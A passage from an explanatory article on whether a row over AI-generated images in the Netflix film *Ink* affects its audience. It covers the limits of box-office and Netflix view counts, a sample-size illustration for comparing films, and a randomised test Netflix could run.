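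There will be no box office figures until the film opens. Netflix doesn't usually publish takings for its cinema releases, so the first useful numbers will probably come from the British release in January. Netflix also publishes weekly lists of its most popular films, which calculate "views" by dividing the total hours watched by the running time, so 5.8 million hours of *Ink* would count as 3 million views. Someone who stops watching in disgust at the Krays adds the same fraction of a view as someone who stops at that moment for another reason, so these figures can't show why people stopped watching.

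### Why one film can't answer the question

Nobody can know how the row affected *Ink*, because that would require comparing the film's actual audience with the audience it would have had without the row.

Too many other things affect the film's box office to isolate the effect of the AI row. It is a British period drama about newspapers, which may put off young Americans, but it has a well-known director and cast. Some people will avoid any film about Murdoch, and others will be annoyed that it isn't harsher on him. Many viewers will wait four weeks to see it at home. The row may even have helped, because it got the film covered on sites like GamesRadar+, whose readers might not otherwise have heard of it.

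It is also hard to tell whether audiences are reacting to a shot's poor quality or to the fact that AI made it. If they laugh at Thatcher, they might have laughed just as much at bad make-up.

Comparing many films would help detect an effect only if it were large. Suppose, for illustration, that takings among otherwise similar films typically vary by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, and that admitting to AI use shrinks a film's audience by 7%, the same percentage as the drop in likes on TikTok. By the formula above, applied to the logarithm of takings, a researcher would need roughly 3,000 films with admitted AI use and 3,000 without. If the admission halved a film's audience, about 33 of each would be enough. An effect that large would probably show up within a few years. A 7% loss could go on for decades without being provable from box office figures, even though it would matter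 a lot to a producer whose film only just broke even.

Netflix could find out much faster by showing a random half of its subscribers a line about AI images on the page for *Ink*, then comparing how many in each half press play and how many finish. Some subscribers would already know from the news, which would shrink the measured difference a little. But with millions of subscribers, even a 1% difference would be easy to see.
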